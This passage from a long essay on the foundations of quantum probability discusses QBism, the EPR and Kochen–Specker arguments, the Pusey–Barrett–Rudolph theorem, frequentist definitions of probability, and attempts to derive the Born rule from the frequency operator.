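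In *The Emperor's New Mind*, Roger Penrose used the second reading to argue that a quantum state is an objective feature of the world. He based this on the fact that, for every pure state, there is a yes/no measurement for which only that state makes "yes" certain. In *Subjective probability and quantum certainty* (2007), Caves, Fuchs and Schack agree that if facts guarantee the "yes", the state must be part of physical reality, but they deny that any facts guarantee that outcome.

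### Two conclusions from one entangled pair

The question is more pressing for an entangled pair of particles, because Ana can then be certain about a particle she has not touched. Suppose she and Ben each have one particle of a pair whose state guarantees that their results agree if both measure along z, or if both measure along x. If Ana measures along z and gets "up", she becomes certain that Ben would also get "up" along z, so she assigns his particle the pure state "up along z". If she had measured along x, she would have assigned it "up along x" or "down along x".

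Einstein concluded that the state Ana assigns to Ben's particle is not a real property of the particle, because it depends on how she turns her magnet. Whatever is real about the particle should not depend on that, since Ana may be very far away. Caves and colleagues open their 2001 paper with this argument and take from it the premise that quantum states are states of knowledge. They also cite an experiment by Hugo Zbinden and others on entangled photons, with detectors in relative motion. It ruled out some theories in which measuring one photon physically changes the other, and showed that any such influence would have to travel at least ten million times as fast as light. Someone who believes in real quantum states can accept that figure and suppose that the influence is instantaneous, so Einstein's conclusion still depends on assuming *locality*, meaning that what Ana does makes no immediate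 difference to what is real far away.

In 1935, Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen proposed that if we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing a system, then something real in the system corresponds to that quantity. Ana can predict Ben's result along z without disturbing his particle, so by this criterion the particle must already have a property that determines the result. She could have chosen to predict his result along x instead, so the particle must also have a property that determines that result. No quantum state gives certainty about both results, so the three physicists concluded that quantum mechanics leaves something out.

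The two conclusions are compatible. If both are right, Ben's particle has definite properties, and Ana's state expresses incomplete knowledge of them, as in the toy theory. But her probabilities would come from ignorance, like the roulette player's, and physicists should look for the missing properties. Caves and colleagues wanted Einstein's first conclusion without the second, so they had to deny that a prediction made with certainty implies a property.

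### Forty measurements that cannot all have answers

Convenience was not their only reason for rejecting it. In 1983, the philosopher Allen Stairs used an entangled pair to show that this step conflicts with locality. The 2007 paper gives a version with two three-dimensional particles. If Ana measures hers with three perpendicular axes and finds the second, she becomes certain that a yes/no measurement on Ben's particle would give "yes" for the second axis and "no" for the other two.

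Asher Peres found a set of 33 axes that can be extended to 57, which form 40 perpendicular triples. Ana can measure any of the 40. If certainty about an outcome implies a property that determines it, then whichever triple she chooses, Ben's particle has properties that determine one "yes" and two "no" answers for that triple. If her choice makes no difference to his particle, the particle must have such properties for all 40 triples at once. The Kochen–Specker theorem rules this out, because no labelling of the 57 axes gives every triple exactly one "yes".

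We therefore have to give up either locality or the step from certainty to a property. Caves and colleagues keep locality. They think that assigning the guarantee jointly to both particles, the preparing device and their whole history brings back non-local influences or leads to many worlds. The physicist David Mermin told them that an objective property need not have a location. They answered that if locality holds and the result of measuring Ben's particle is objectively fixed, it is hard to see how the property could fail to be in that particle.

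Fuchs and Stacey defend the same choice with an example that involves no distance. A single particle with four levels, such as a spin-3/2 particle, has the same mathematics as a pair of spin-1/2 particles. Ana can divide its description into two imaginary halves and assign them an entangled state. She will then expect correlations that violate Bell's inequalities, which are limits that local hidden properties would impose. Nobody infers from this that the particle is non-local, so Fuchs and Stacey see no reason to infer it for a separated pair. The example shows that the mathematics alone doesn't imply non-locality. It is less effective against someone who thinks distance is a reason to expect independent properties, because no distance separates the two halves of the single particle.

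### Probability 1 as a belief

According to the 2007 paper, a measurement result is a fact for the agent, but a probability never is, even when it equals 1. The paper uses the philosopher Alan White's distinction between the certainty of people and the certainty of things. A gambler can feel certain that red will come up next even when it is not certain to. Similarly, when Ana becomes certain of Ben's result, only her expectations have changed. Her certainty does not require anything to have happened to his particle or to have been present in it beforehand.

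Caves and colleagues argue that Ana's certainty depends on a prior belief even when the particle comes from a machine whose settings are public and whose particles all give "up along z". This case seems to be a counterexample because her certainty appears to rest on facts about the machine. They describe a machine that contains a spin-1/2 particle of its own. It first flips this particle if the incoming one is "down", then flips the incoming particle if its own is now "down". If the machine's particle starts as "up", the incoming particle always leaves as "up", whatever state it had before, and likewise for "down". An agent's prediction therefore depends on the state they assign to the machine's particle. They can examine the machine more closely, but any complete description of it has to include a quantum state for some part, and Caves and colleagues regard that state as somebody's prior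 belief too.

This assumes a point that critics dispute. Someone who thinks that states are objective can reply that the machine's particle really is "up", whatever anyone believes. Caves and colleagues recognise this, and conclude that anyone who wants facts to determine the prepared state must also treat the machine's own state as a fact. The example therefore counts against the compromise view that ordinary facts about laboratory equipment determine quantum states that are themselves only knowledge. One can still consistently hold that all states are objective or that all are subjective, and the example gives no reason to prefer the subjective view.

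### How the position changed

In a footnote to the 2007 paper, the three physicists write that they had been confused about certainty and pure states, and had made statements about preparation "that we would now regard as misleading or even wrong". Fuchs had held the old view for years. Stacey quotes a September 1996 letter to Mermin that already contains the phrase "maximal information is not complete".

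Letters that Fuchs began writing in 2001, after a conference in Växjö, Sweden, show the view changing. He collected them as "Quantum States: What the Hell Are They?", subtitled "The Post-Växjö Phase Transition". On a Perimeter Institute web page, *Wherein I give some evidence*, he says they trace his move away from treating information or knowledge as the essence of the quantum state. In *The Anti-Växjö Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, written in April 2002, he recommends the letters as a record of his "forming" view. He also warns that some material on Caves's website is not completely in line with that view, so the co-authors were already diverging within months of their joint paper.

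Fuchs and Schack later gave up the slogan because they came to think that "not complete" suggests hidden facts about the particle, even if one adds that nobody can complete the information. Unlike them, Caves does not subscribe to QBism, as he confirmed to Stacey in 2019.

The present position is more radical than the 2007 paper's. Fuchs and Stacey compare a pure state to a person's complete faith that their partner will never cheat, which does not prevent the partner from cheating. Likewise, Ana's state has no "ontic hold" on the particle, so the outcome can still be "down" even though her probability for "up" is 1. If it is, her rules give her no new state, because the Lüders rule divides zero by zero for an outcome of probability zero. She would have to rethink the beliefs that led to her original state.

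The conditional part of the 2001 argument still holds after this change. If Ana is certain of "up along z", she should still assign probability 3/4 to "up" along an axis 60 degrees from z, because the Born rule relates her own probabilities to one another. But QBists no longer claim that everyone with the same information must assign the same state. They have therefore lost their most direct answer to the worry about the eccentric physicist, who can now be certain of "up along x" for reasons that nobody else accepts, as long as his other betting prices are consistent with that certainty.

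### Does a run of successes need an explanation?

Suppose Ana measures a thousand particles along z, certain of "up" each time, and gets "up" a thousand times. Caves and colleagues deny that something about the particles must explain this, because only "down" would surprise her. She has already considered everything she thinks relevant, and learning that each particle carried an instruction to give "up" would not make her more certain.

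They are right about her surprise, but people also ask for explanations of things they fully expect, such as the sunrise. Caves and colleagues partly accept this. They say that a scientist working within quantum theory should stop looking for hidden instructions, because the arguments of Bell and of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen rule out a local explanation of that kind. In their view, the absence of a mechanism may be the most important lesson of the theory.

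Stairs later criticized their paper in "A loose and separate certainty". The title recalls Hume, to whom all events seemed "entirely loose and separate", and it points to a difficulty for QBism. If nothing in the world connects the preparation with the results, Ana's thousand "up"s are unconnected events that she happened to expect. QBists can answer, as subjectivists did about the ravens, that everyone has to start from some unexplained regularity. Still, someone who believes in a property can explain all thousand results with one assumption, while QBism explains Ana's expectations but not their success. Stairs's 1983 argument doesn't help QBists here, because it rules out only local properties, and a non-local one could still explain the run.

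The philosopher Christopher Timpson, in *Quantum Bayesianism* (2008), raises a problem about what Ana can say. G. E. Moore noticed that "It is raining, but I don't believe it" is not a contradiction, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Ana seems committed to a similar sentence, "I am certain that the result will be 'up', but it is not certain that it will be." White's distinction keeps the two halves consistent. But White also held that people use "it is certain" to express their own certainty, and in that case Ana withdraws in the second half what she expressed in the first. She can avoid this by saying what QBists mean, that nothing in the particle guarantees the result.

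### Mohrhoff's objections

Like Caves and colleagues, Mohrhoff accepts in *Objective probability and quantum fuzziness* that no property of a system guarantees a result, even when the result is certain, and he prefers the Bayesian reading of probability to frequencies and propensities. But he denies that Ana and Ben may legitimately assign different pure states to one particle. If Ana assigns "up along z" and Ben "up along x", Ana considers "down along z" impossible and Ben considers "down along x" impossible, yet every density operator gives a positive probability to at least one of these results. QBists can accept this and reply that it shows only that two coherent people disagree. Mohrhoff remarks in a footnote that mere beliefs can be inconsistent with one another.

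He also rejects the machine with a particle inside. In his view, a device counts as a preparation device only if its own initial state doesn't affect what it prepares. He claims that exchanging the roles of the two particles gives such a device, but it doesn't, because the prepared particle's final state still depends on the other's initial state. His better example is an ordinary magnet with a filter that lets through only "up along z". To predict the result at a second magnet, a physicist needs only the angle between the two magnets, and nobody's prior beliefs seem to affect the prediction.

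Caves and colleagues can answer that the physicist treats the equipment as a working filter because of experience, the manufacturer's specifications and earlier tests. They are right that this evidence does not logically imply a state. But Mohrhoff's example shows that it leaves little room for disagreement in practice, since hardly any physicist would assign a different state after such tests.

Mohrhoff's most serious objection is that someone's uncertainty could not keep an atom from collapsing. He attributes a hydrogen atom's stability to an objective fuzziness in the relative position and momentum of its parts. Quantum probabilities measure this fuzziness, he argues, so they cannot be just someone's uncertainty. The 2007 paper contains a possible reply in its discussion of a melting ice cube. An agent's probabilities are part of the reason for predicting that the ice will melt, but not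 part of why it melts. A QBist can likewise say that the quantum state explains why physicists expect the atom to be stable, but that its stability does not depend on their expectations.

This answers the charge that beliefs would have to hold atoms together. But classical physics also explains the ice cube's melting by the motions of its molecules, and QBism has no comparable explanation for the atom. DeBrota and Stacey (2018) acknowledge in *FAQBism* that QBism so far offers little account of what the world is made of. They regard such an account as the goal of their research and see no need to supply one in advance.

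Barnum (2010), in *Quantum knowledge, quantum belief, quantum reality*, tries to avoid choosing between the two sides. Barnum accepts that probabilities belong to people and guide their decisions, but argues that in some situations a probability, or even a quantum state, can usefully count as objectively correct. This view fits the example of the physicist with the filter well. But anyone who holds it must explain what makes the state correct, and if that is a fact that guarantees "up", Penrose's argument applies again.

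### The Pusey–Barrett–Rudolph theorem

In late 2011, Matthew Pusey, Jonathan Barrett and Terry Rudolph derived a theorem that many people took as proof that quantum states are real. It concerns the view, which combines Einstein's two conclusions, that a particle has real properties and that the quantum state expresses incomplete knowledge of them.

The theorem assumes that every particle has an underlying physical state, written λ, which determines the probability of each result of each measurement. A machine that prepares "up along z" may produce different λ's on different occasions. The quantum state is *ontic*, or real, if each λ can come from only one pure state. It is *epistemic*, or a matter of knowledge, if some λ's can come from more than one. In Spekkens's toy theory, hidden state 1 is compatible with both "1 or 2" and "1 or 3", so the toy states are epistemic.

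The theorem also assumes that particles prepared independently have independent λ's. *Questioning the absoluteness of free choices when internalized in Wigner's friend scenarios* (2026) summarises a simple case with the states "up along z" and "up along x". Suppose some λ's can occur with either state, and each preparation produces one of these λ's with probability at least q. Two machines each prepare one particle in either state. With probability at least q², both particles have such λ's, so their physical states are compatible with all four combinations of preparations.

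Quantum theory allows a joint measurement on the two particles with four outcomes, whose Born-rule probabilities are:

| States prepared | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z and z | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| z and x | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x and z | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| x and x | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

If both particles in a pair have shared λ's, the pair might have come from "z and z", for which outcome 1 never occurs, so its λ's must give outcome 1 probability zero. The pair might also have come from "z and x", so its λ's must give outcome 2 probability zero, and the same reasoning applies to outcomes 3 and 4. But the measurement must have an outcome. The contradiction disappears only if q is zero, which means that the two states share no λ's. The general theorem extends this to every pair of different pure states.

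If both assumptions hold and quantum predictions are correct, a quantum state cannot be only information about an underlying physical state. Leifer's review *Is the quantum state real?* (2014) describes the theorem as covering a broad class of realist approaches, and also discusses criticisms of its assumptions. One can keep the epistemic view by denying that independent machines produce independent λ's, but then the physical states produced in two separate laboratories would have to be connected.

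QBists reject the first assumption. According to DeBrota and Stacey, Ana's state concerns her own future experiences, and she has no reason to calculate her probabilities by averaging over λ's. Such averaging uses the ordinary law of total probability, which already gave the wrong answer when we applied it to the tetrahedron measurement that Ana did not make. They add that Pusey, Barrett and Rudolph themselves say their result does not affect views like QBism. *Quantum Reconstructions as Stepping Stones toward Psi-Doxastic Interpretations?* (2024) explains the difference by distinguishing knowledge from belief. One can know only what is true, so a state of knowledge must be about some fact, but a belief need not be. The paper therefore calls QBism *doxastic*, from the Greek word for belief, and says that people often misread the theorem as excluding every view except the ontic one.

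This reply is logically sound, but it will not satisfy those who think physics must describe something like λ. DeBrota and Stacey mention a philosopher of physics who said that anyone who rejects an equivalent assumption does not believe in physics at all, and they attribute this view to a lack of imagination. They also claim that the theorem helps compel the QBist view. That claim goes too far, because theories with real quantum states, such as Bohmian mechanics and many worlds, are equally compatible with the theorem.

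The theorem does make it harder to return to the view of 2001. DeBrota and Stacey doubt that anyone ever held the intermediate position it rules out, but the phrase "states of knowledge", combined with maximal information about a system, suggests that position. The proof uses an idea from Caves, Fuchs and Schack, who asked in 2002 when different people's quantum states are compatible. Each outcome in the table is one that somebody who knew the preparation would have considered impossible.

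## Many systems in the same known state

When Ana sends one particle through her magnet, a single result of "up" or "down" cannot confirm that the probability of "up" was 3/4. Physicists test such probabilities by preparing many particles and counting the results. A subjectivist therefore has to explain why someone who assigns probabilities to single particles should expect any particular count. A frequentist hopes instead to derive the probabilities from the counts.

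### From one particle to a thousand

Suppose Ana has a thousand spin-1/2 particles and is certain that each would give "up" if measured along z. She plans to measure them all with the magnet turned 60 degrees from z. Her certainty fixes each particle's pure state, and so the probability of 3/4 that it gives "up" along the new direction. To extend this to the whole collection, Caves and colleagues assume that the tensor product describes the joint system. They also assume that something other than spin, such as position, distinguishes the particles, so that the special symmetry rules for identical particles do not matter.

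If Ana is certain of "up along z" for every particle, she is also certain that measuring all thousand along z would give "up" every time. The operator for that joint result is the one-dimensional projector Π ⊗ Π ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ Π, and the only density operator that gives it probability 1 is the projector itself. Her joint state is therefore a product state, with no correlations between the particles. Agents who are less certain have more freedom. Someone who gives "up" probability 1/2 in every direction for each of two particles may assign the pair a product state or an entangled one.

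By the Born rule, measuring every particle in the same way then gives i.i.d. results. If a measurement has D outcomes with probabilities p₁, …, p_D, the probability that they occur n₁, …, n_D times is

N!/(n₁! ⋯ n_D!) × p₁^n₁ ⋯ p_D^n_D.

This is the multinomial distribution. For Ana's two outcomes, the expected count is 750 "up"s in a thousand, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¾ × ¼), or about 14. She gives a probability of about 97 per cent to a count between 720 and 780, but only about 3 per cent to exactly 750. With a million particles, the standard deviation grows to 433, but that is only 0.04 per cent of the total.

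### Is the link tighter than in classical physics?

Caves and his co-authors go further and claim that, in a certain sense, "the equality between probability and limiting frequency holds only in quantum mechanics". They argue, following Jaynes, that an agent can be sure that classical trials are identical only by knowing everything about them. But an agent who knows everything about a Newtonian coin toss can predict the result, and so gives heads a probability of 0 or 1. An agent who gives heads 3/4 must be ignorant of something, which might vary from toss to toss or affect all the tosses in the same way. A strict i.i.d. assignment with probability 3/4 is therefore never justified for such coins. Ana, by contrast, has maximal information about each particle and still gives "up" 3/4.

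The argument works against Newtonian coins, but having the same maximal information about each system is a demanding condition. Ana must be certain of every particle's state, without the slightest suspicion that the machine is faulty. Suppose only 500 of the thousand particles give "up", which is 18 standard deviations below what she expected. If her joint state is a pure product, she must still price the next "up" at 75 cents, whereas a real experimenter would check the machine. If Ana had initially assigned a probability of one in a million to all the particles being in the state at the centre of the ball, where "up" has probability 1/2, the odds would now favour that possibility by more than 10⁵⁶ to one. But then her joint state would not have been a pure product and her assignment would not have been i.i.d. Strict independence is therefore an idealization in the quantum laboratory as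 well. Caves, Fuchs and Schack later came to regard certainty as a belief that no facts guarantee, so they can say that the i.i.d. assignment follows from Ana's certainty, but not that anything obliges her to be certain.

The link is also probably not specific to quantum mechanics. In a world without quantum theory, a law could give every coin of a certain kind an irreducible chance of 3/4 of landing heads, independently of all other tosses. An agent who knew the law and followed the Principal Principle would have the same i.i.d. assignment as Ana and expect the same counts. Caves and colleagues could reply that this agent takes both the number and the independence from a law about chances, while Ana derives them from her certainty and the structure of quantum measurements. The 3/4 does come from a different source in each case, but that does not make Ana's link to frequency any stronger.

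Spekkens's toy theory provides a similar link without chances. An observer who has the same knowledge of each of many systems, and as much as the theory allows, also makes an i.i.d. assignment, with probability 1/2 for each result of some tests. The 2001 argument requires a theory in which the most an agent can know still leaves some results open, and quantum mechanics is one of several such theories. Ichikawa compares classical and quantum probability from a Bayesian standpoint and finds that both have the same relation to frequency, except for a slight change to Laplace's rule of succession when there are few observations.

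### The laws of large numbers

Two theorems describe how Ana's expectations sharpen as the number of particles grows. Let f_N be the fraction of "up"s among N particles and p the probability of "up" for each. By the *weak law of large numbers*, for every margin ε greater than zero,

P(|f_N − p| ≥ ε) → 0 as N → ∞.

The proof uses the bound p(1 − p)/(Nε²) on the probability that the observed frequency differs from p by at least ε. For p = 3/4, a thousand particles and a margin of 0.05, the bound is 7.5 per cent, while the actual probability is about 0.03 per cent.

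The *strong law* concerns endless sequences:

P(f_N → p as N → ∞) = 1.

These theorems cannot define the probability of "up" as the number that the frequency approaches, because both formulas already contain a probability, P. Under the weak law, "probability 3/4" would mean that the frequency will very probably be close to 3/4, and "very probably" then needs a definition too. It could mean that most runs of a thousand particles have such a frequency, but that is also only probable, because an unusual series of runs is possible. The strong law replaces "very probably" with "with probability 1", which is still a probability. Caves and Schack, in *Properties of the frequency operator do not imply the quantum probability postulate*, therefore call such definitions inherently circular. On their view, one can infer properties of frequencies from probabilities, but not the reverse.

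*On Quantum Bayesianism* (2020) quotes a dialogue in which a Bayesian keeps asking a frequentist what "likely" means, and answers that no physical law is tested in the limit. The Lorentz force law, which gives the force on a moving charge, also holds exactly only in a limit that no experiment reaches, yet nobody concludes that it isn't objective. This fairly answers anyone who rejects objective probabilities just because real experiments are finite. It doesn't remove the circularity, because we need probability to state a law of large numbers, whereas we can explain what a force is without the Lorentz law.

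Another reply, in *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), avoids the word "probability" by reading the weak law as a statement about what is *typical*. On this reading, nearly all long sequences have a frequency close to p, where "nearly all" is defined by a mathematical measure on sets of sequences. The choice of measure then has to be justified. If we count all sequences of a thousand results equally, nearly all of them have about 500 "up"s, whatever state the particles are in. To make 750 typical, the measure must give each "up" three times the weight of a "down". *Reviving Frequentism* names Bohmian mechanics as a candidate for a deterministic theory beneath quantum mechanics, and accepts that other kinds of probability are needed where typicality provides none.

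### Frequentism without the theorems

Frequentists can also leave the theorems aside and define probability as a frequency, either in the trials that actually take place or in an endless sequence that might have taken place. The philosopher Alan Hájek has collected fifteen arguments against each definition, and *Mises redux-redux* (Hájek, 2010) covers the one based on actual trials. One of the main problems with that definition is that a frequency in a finite number of trials is always a rational number. If the magnet is 45 degrees from the state's arrow, the Born rule gives "up" a probability of (2 + √2)/4, or about 0.854. This number is irrational, so it can't be the exact frequency of "up" in any finite number of trials.

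In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism*, Hájek notes that the limiting frequency in an endless sequence of trials can depend on their order. For example, if a coin alternates between heads and tails forever, the limiting frequency of heads is 1/2. Suppose we reorder the same tosses by repeatedly taking the next two heads and then the next tail. We never run out of either, and every toss still appears exactly once, but the limiting frequency of heads becomes 2/3.

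In *Probabilities are single-case, or nothing*, the physicist Appleby describes how conversations with Fuchs led him to give up frequentism. He imagines an infinite universe in which half the radium nuclei within 10¹⁰⁰ light years of Earth decay within 1,600 years, while half of those farther away decay within a second. If probability is defined as frequency in an infinite collection, the half-life of radium is one second, because the nuclei near us are a negligible fraction of the total. But physicists on Earth need the figure of 1,600 years.

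A frequentist will probably say that such a sudden change is unlikely. Appleby compares it with a sequence that starts with many coin tosses and continues forever with rolls of a die, where a 1 counts as "heads". Nobody would use the coin tosses to predict the frequency among the rolls. We make such a prediction for a single coin because we think the probability of heads stays the same. But it can stay the same from toss to toss only if each toss has a probability, which frequentists deny.

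Some frequentists use finite runs and treat very improbable results as practically impossible. Appleby points out that every sequence of a hundred tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so by this rule we could reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair before tossing it. He gives the example of a machine that displays a random 20-digit number. Machines from a faulty batch produce only numbers below 10¹⁰. If a new machine displays 00000000005678435211, the owner should suspect a fault. This number is improbable for either kind of machine, with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ for a sound one and 10⁻¹⁰ for a faulty one. The owner's conclusion should depend on the ratio of these probabilities and on how common faulty machines are. If only one machine in 10²⁰ is faulty, the owner should not worry. The owner makes this inference from a single trial, and Appleby argues that inferences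 from long runs follow the same logic.

Appleby also considers how experimenters choose their runs. Someone who wants to measure a coin's probability of heads will toss it the same way each time, because mixing visibly different methods would make the count meaningless. Anyone who takes this precaution assumes that each toss has a probability that the method could change. The argument supports probabilities for single trials, but it does not show that they are degrees of belief, and he notes that they could also be propensities. A subjectivist can describe the same precaution without assuming a constant probability, as an attempt to make tosses that the experimenter will judge exchangeable.

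### Frequencies as approximations

*Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger, 2022) offers perhaps the best current defence of frequentism. It relies on John Norton's distinction between describing a real system inexactly and inventing an ideal system that resembles it. A sphere of radius r has a surface-to-volume ratio of 3/r, which approaches zero as r grows. Zero is a good approximation of the ratio for a huge sphere, even though there is no infinite sphere. Similarly, frequentists can use a limiting value to describe a finite run without believing in an endless one. Reordering an endless sequence can change its limit, but this does not matter if frequentists are not claiming to describe such a sequence.

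Steeger defines the probability of an outcome in a finite class of trials as a suitable limiting value that approximates the actual frequency within a chosen tolerance. For ordinary coin tosses, 1/2 is close enough if the tolerance is 0.05. But Persi Diaconis and colleagues found that a tossed coin lands on the side it started on about 51 per cent of the time, so an investigator with a tolerance below 0.01 and about a quarter of a million tosses would need a different description. Steeger concedes that the choice of tolerance introduces a large subjective element. He aims to explain only the objective probabilities of science.

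This makes good sense of how scientists use limits, but makes an unusual run hard to describe. If someone tosses a new coin a hundred times, gets 60 heads and then melts it down, the probability of heads for that class of tosses has to be close to 0.6, so we can't say that the coin was fair and the run a little lucky. The definition also gives Ana no number for a single particle before she measures it, unless she places the particle in a larger class. She then has to judge which particles belong with it, as Appleby's experimenter did for methods of tossing.

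*A unified interpretation of probability* (2026) accepts this consequence for quantum systems. It argues from the practice of physics that a property of a single system has a probability only if physicists can measure the property on an ensemble of such systems. That is a reasonable account of how physicists check probabilities, but they also assign probabilities in other cases. Schack, in *Quantum theory from four of Hardy's axioms*, gives the example of a pulse of light from a distant star. A physicist would want to assign it a quantum state, though no laboratory device prepared it.

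### Frequency as something to measure

Quantum mechanics seemed to offer frequentists a way around the circularity, because its states are vectors, whose lengths and angles can be defined without probability. We can write a pure state as a vector ψ of length 1. For Ana's tilted magnet, ψ has a component of length √3/2 along "up" and one of length 1/2 along "down". By the Born rule, the probabilities of "up" and "down" are the squares of these lengths, 3/4 and 1/4.

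A weaker rule than the Born rule covers only outcomes that are certain. Each measurable quantity has an operator, which only multiplies some vectors, called its *eigenvectors*, by a number, the *eigenvalue*. If a system's state is an eigenvector, measuring the quantity is certain to give the corresponding eigenvalue. David Finkelstein in 1963 and James Hartle in 1968 independently tried to derive the Born rule from this weaker one.

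They treated the frequency itself as a measurable quantity. Let P_r be the projector for "up" on particle number r. The *frequency operator* is the average

F_N = (P₁ + P₂ + ⋯ + P_N)/N.

With two particles, for example, the frequency operator multiplies the state "up, up" by 1, "up, down" and "down, up" by 1/2, and "down, down" by 0. One can measure it by measuring each particle and calculating the fraction that are "up".

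Now let Ψ_N be the state in which all N particles have the state ψ, and let q be the squared length of ψ's component along "up". If Ψ_N were an eigenvector of F_N with eigenvalue q, the frequency would be certain to equal q. For a finite number of particles this is not quite true (unless q is 0 or 1), but the error is small:

‖F_NΨ_N − qΨ_N‖² = q(1 − q)/N,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. To see why, we can divide the error into one part for each particle, (P_r − q)Ψ_N/N. Each part has squared length q(1 − q)/N², and the parts for different particles are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras's theorem we can add the squared lengths, and the N parts together give q(1 − q)/N. If we try some other number s in place of q, the squared error is (s − q)² + q(1 − q)/N, which does not approach zero.

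This result, the Finkelstein–Hartle theorem, singles out the Born rule's number without assuming anything about probability. Caves and Schack accept it as mathematics. Finkelstein inferred that Ψ_N is "nearly an eigenstate" of the frequency operator when N is large. If so, a measurement should give a frequency close to q.

### What "nearly" leaves out

Caves and Schack's first objection uses an observation that the physicist Euan Squires made in 1990. For q = 1/2, we can compare the error in the eigenvalue equation with the squared overlap between Ψ_N and the states with exactly half "up"s:

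| Particles | Length of the error | Squared overlap with frequency 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.0080 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00080 |

With 10,000 particles, the state satisfies the equation to within 0.005, but it is spread over hundreds of frequencies close to 1/2, and its squared overlap with any one frequency is at most about 0.008. With more particles, the equation becomes more accurate, but the state moves further from every state that has a definite frequency. The rule about certainty therefore does not apply to the original state, even approximately.

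Almost all of the state's squared length belongs to frequencies near 1/2. Concluding that other frequencies will hardly ever occur requires treating a small squared length as a small probability, which is the Born rule. Anyone who assumes that rule for single particles can derive the weak law directly, without the frequency operator.

### An endless row of particles

Hartle tried to remove the remaining error by considering infinitely many particles, all in the state ψ. In 1989, Edward Farhi, Jeffrey Goldstone and Sam Gutmann pointed out that the theorem for finite numbers of particles does not determine how the frequency operator acts on infinitely many.

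The overlap between two product states is the product of the overlaps for the individual particles. Each of Ana's particles has an overlap of √3/2, or about 0.87, with "up". For a hundred particles, the overlap between her state and a hundred "up"s is below one in a million, and for an endless row it is zero. Her endless row also has zero overlap with every other definite sequence of "up"s and "down"s. The space of endless rows divides into uncountably many parts, or *components*, at right angles to one another. Two product states belong to the same component if they are essentially identical from some particle onwards. The finite frequency operators determine the frequency to assign to each definite sequence, but the repetition of ψ lies in a different component from all of them.

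In 1995 Gutmann defined the infinite frequency operator on this component by giving every sequence of results its Born-rule probability. The strong law of large numbers then implies that the frequency is q with probability 1, so under his definition every state in the component is an eigenvector with eigenvalue q. Gutmann could assume the Born rule because he wasn't trying to derive it. Caves and Schack show what happens if we start from a different rule.

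Suppose the probability of a result is proportional to the fourth power of the component's length instead of the square. For Ana's particles the fourth powers are 9/16 and 1/16, and dividing by their sum gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The strong law applies equally well to these numbers, and the repetition of ψ becomes an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The resulting operator also agrees with the finite ones on every definite sequence, as it would under any rule that gives probability 0 to a component of length 0 and probability 1 to a component of length 1. The infinite operator therefore depends on the rule we chose for a single particle.

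Farhi, Goldstone and Gutmann claimed to derive the Born rule's eigenvalues from the geometry of the space alone. In the component that contains the repetition of ψ, they constructed a new set of vectors, one for each sequence of results, and showed that only the Born-rule weights are compatible with them. Caves and Schack accept this calculation and defend it against an earlier criticism by Andrés Cassinello and José Luis Sánchez-Gómez. But the new vectors have infinite length, so they do not belong to the space of states, and Caves and Schack see no physical reason why such vectors should determine the frequencies.

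Landsman (2008) gives defenders a better reply in *Macroscopic observables and the Born rule*, showing that within this component the finite frequency operators converge to q times the identity. If we require the infinite operator to be the limit of the finite ones, with convergence measured by the lengths of vectors, its eigenvalue must be 0.75, not 0.9. *Postulates and measurements in Everett's Quantum Mechanics* (2016) also requires convergence to be measured by length. It adds that Squires was wrong to conclude from the shrinking overlaps that the endless repetition is at right angles to all states of definite frequency. But it finds that Hartle and his successors did not prove the Born rule.

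The requirement is natural, but it assumes that states that differ by a short vector will behave alike. Someone who believed the fourth-power rule would deny this. With a thousand of Ana's particles, the part of the state with 850 or more "up"s has a squared length below 10⁻¹³. Deleting it barely changes the vector. But under the fourth-power rule for individual results, a count of at least 850 is almost certain before the deletion and impossible after it. If we treat that part as negligible because it is short, we are again assuming something very close to the Born rule.

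*Summing to Uncertainty* finds a further gap in Hartle's derivation when the particles are in a mixed state. Suppose one machine tosses a coin for each particle to decide whether to prepare it "up along z" or "down along z", while another tosses a coin once and prepares every particle the same way. Each particle has the same density operator in both cases, but "up" should have frequency 1/2 in an infinite sequence from the first machine and 0 or 1 in one from the second. Hartle's postulates do not specify which infinite sequence corresponds to a given mixed state, and the paper argues that he needs an additivity assumption to do so.

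### Why the right eigenvalue would not be enough

Caves and Schack then grant that the infinite operator has the eigenvalue q, but argue that the Born rule still does not follow. One reason is that probability 1 does not mean certainty in an endless sequence. Each particular sequence of tosses of a fair coin, including endless heads, has probability zero, but if someone could toss the coin forever, one of those sequences would occur. The eigenvalue equation for the infinite operator expresses the strong law, so it implies only that the frequency will be q with probability 1. Frequentists could stipulate that the frequency is certain to be q, but this would be a stronger assumption than the Born rule, and no experiment could test it.

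Another problem is that a limiting frequency does not depend on any finite part of the sequence. If we replace the first billion results with "down", the limit stays the same. In the quantum description, every component contains all the possible states of the first N particles, however large N is. Ana could therefore learn nothing about her thousand particles even from a guarantee that the frequency will eventually approach 3/4. Caves and Schack note that the same problem affects an operator that Sidney Coleman and Andrew Lesniewski devised to test whether an endless sequence is random.

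### What does select the Born rule

To exclude the fourth-power rule, Caves and Schack need to assume that limiting frequencies are noncontextual. Consider a three-dimensional system whose components along e₁, e₂ and e₃ have squared lengths 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Under the fourth-power rule, the frequency of e₁ is

(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16) = 2/3.

Now keep e₁ and turn the other two axes by 45 degrees, so that one of them lines up with the rest of the state. The squared lengths become 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the frequency of e₁ falls to 1/2. The Born rule gives 1/2 in both cases. By Gleason's theorem, in three or more dimensions only rules of the Born form avoid this dependence on the other outcomes. (For spin-1/2 particles, the assumption must also cover generalized measurements, as it did when it excluded Ana's cubed cosine.)

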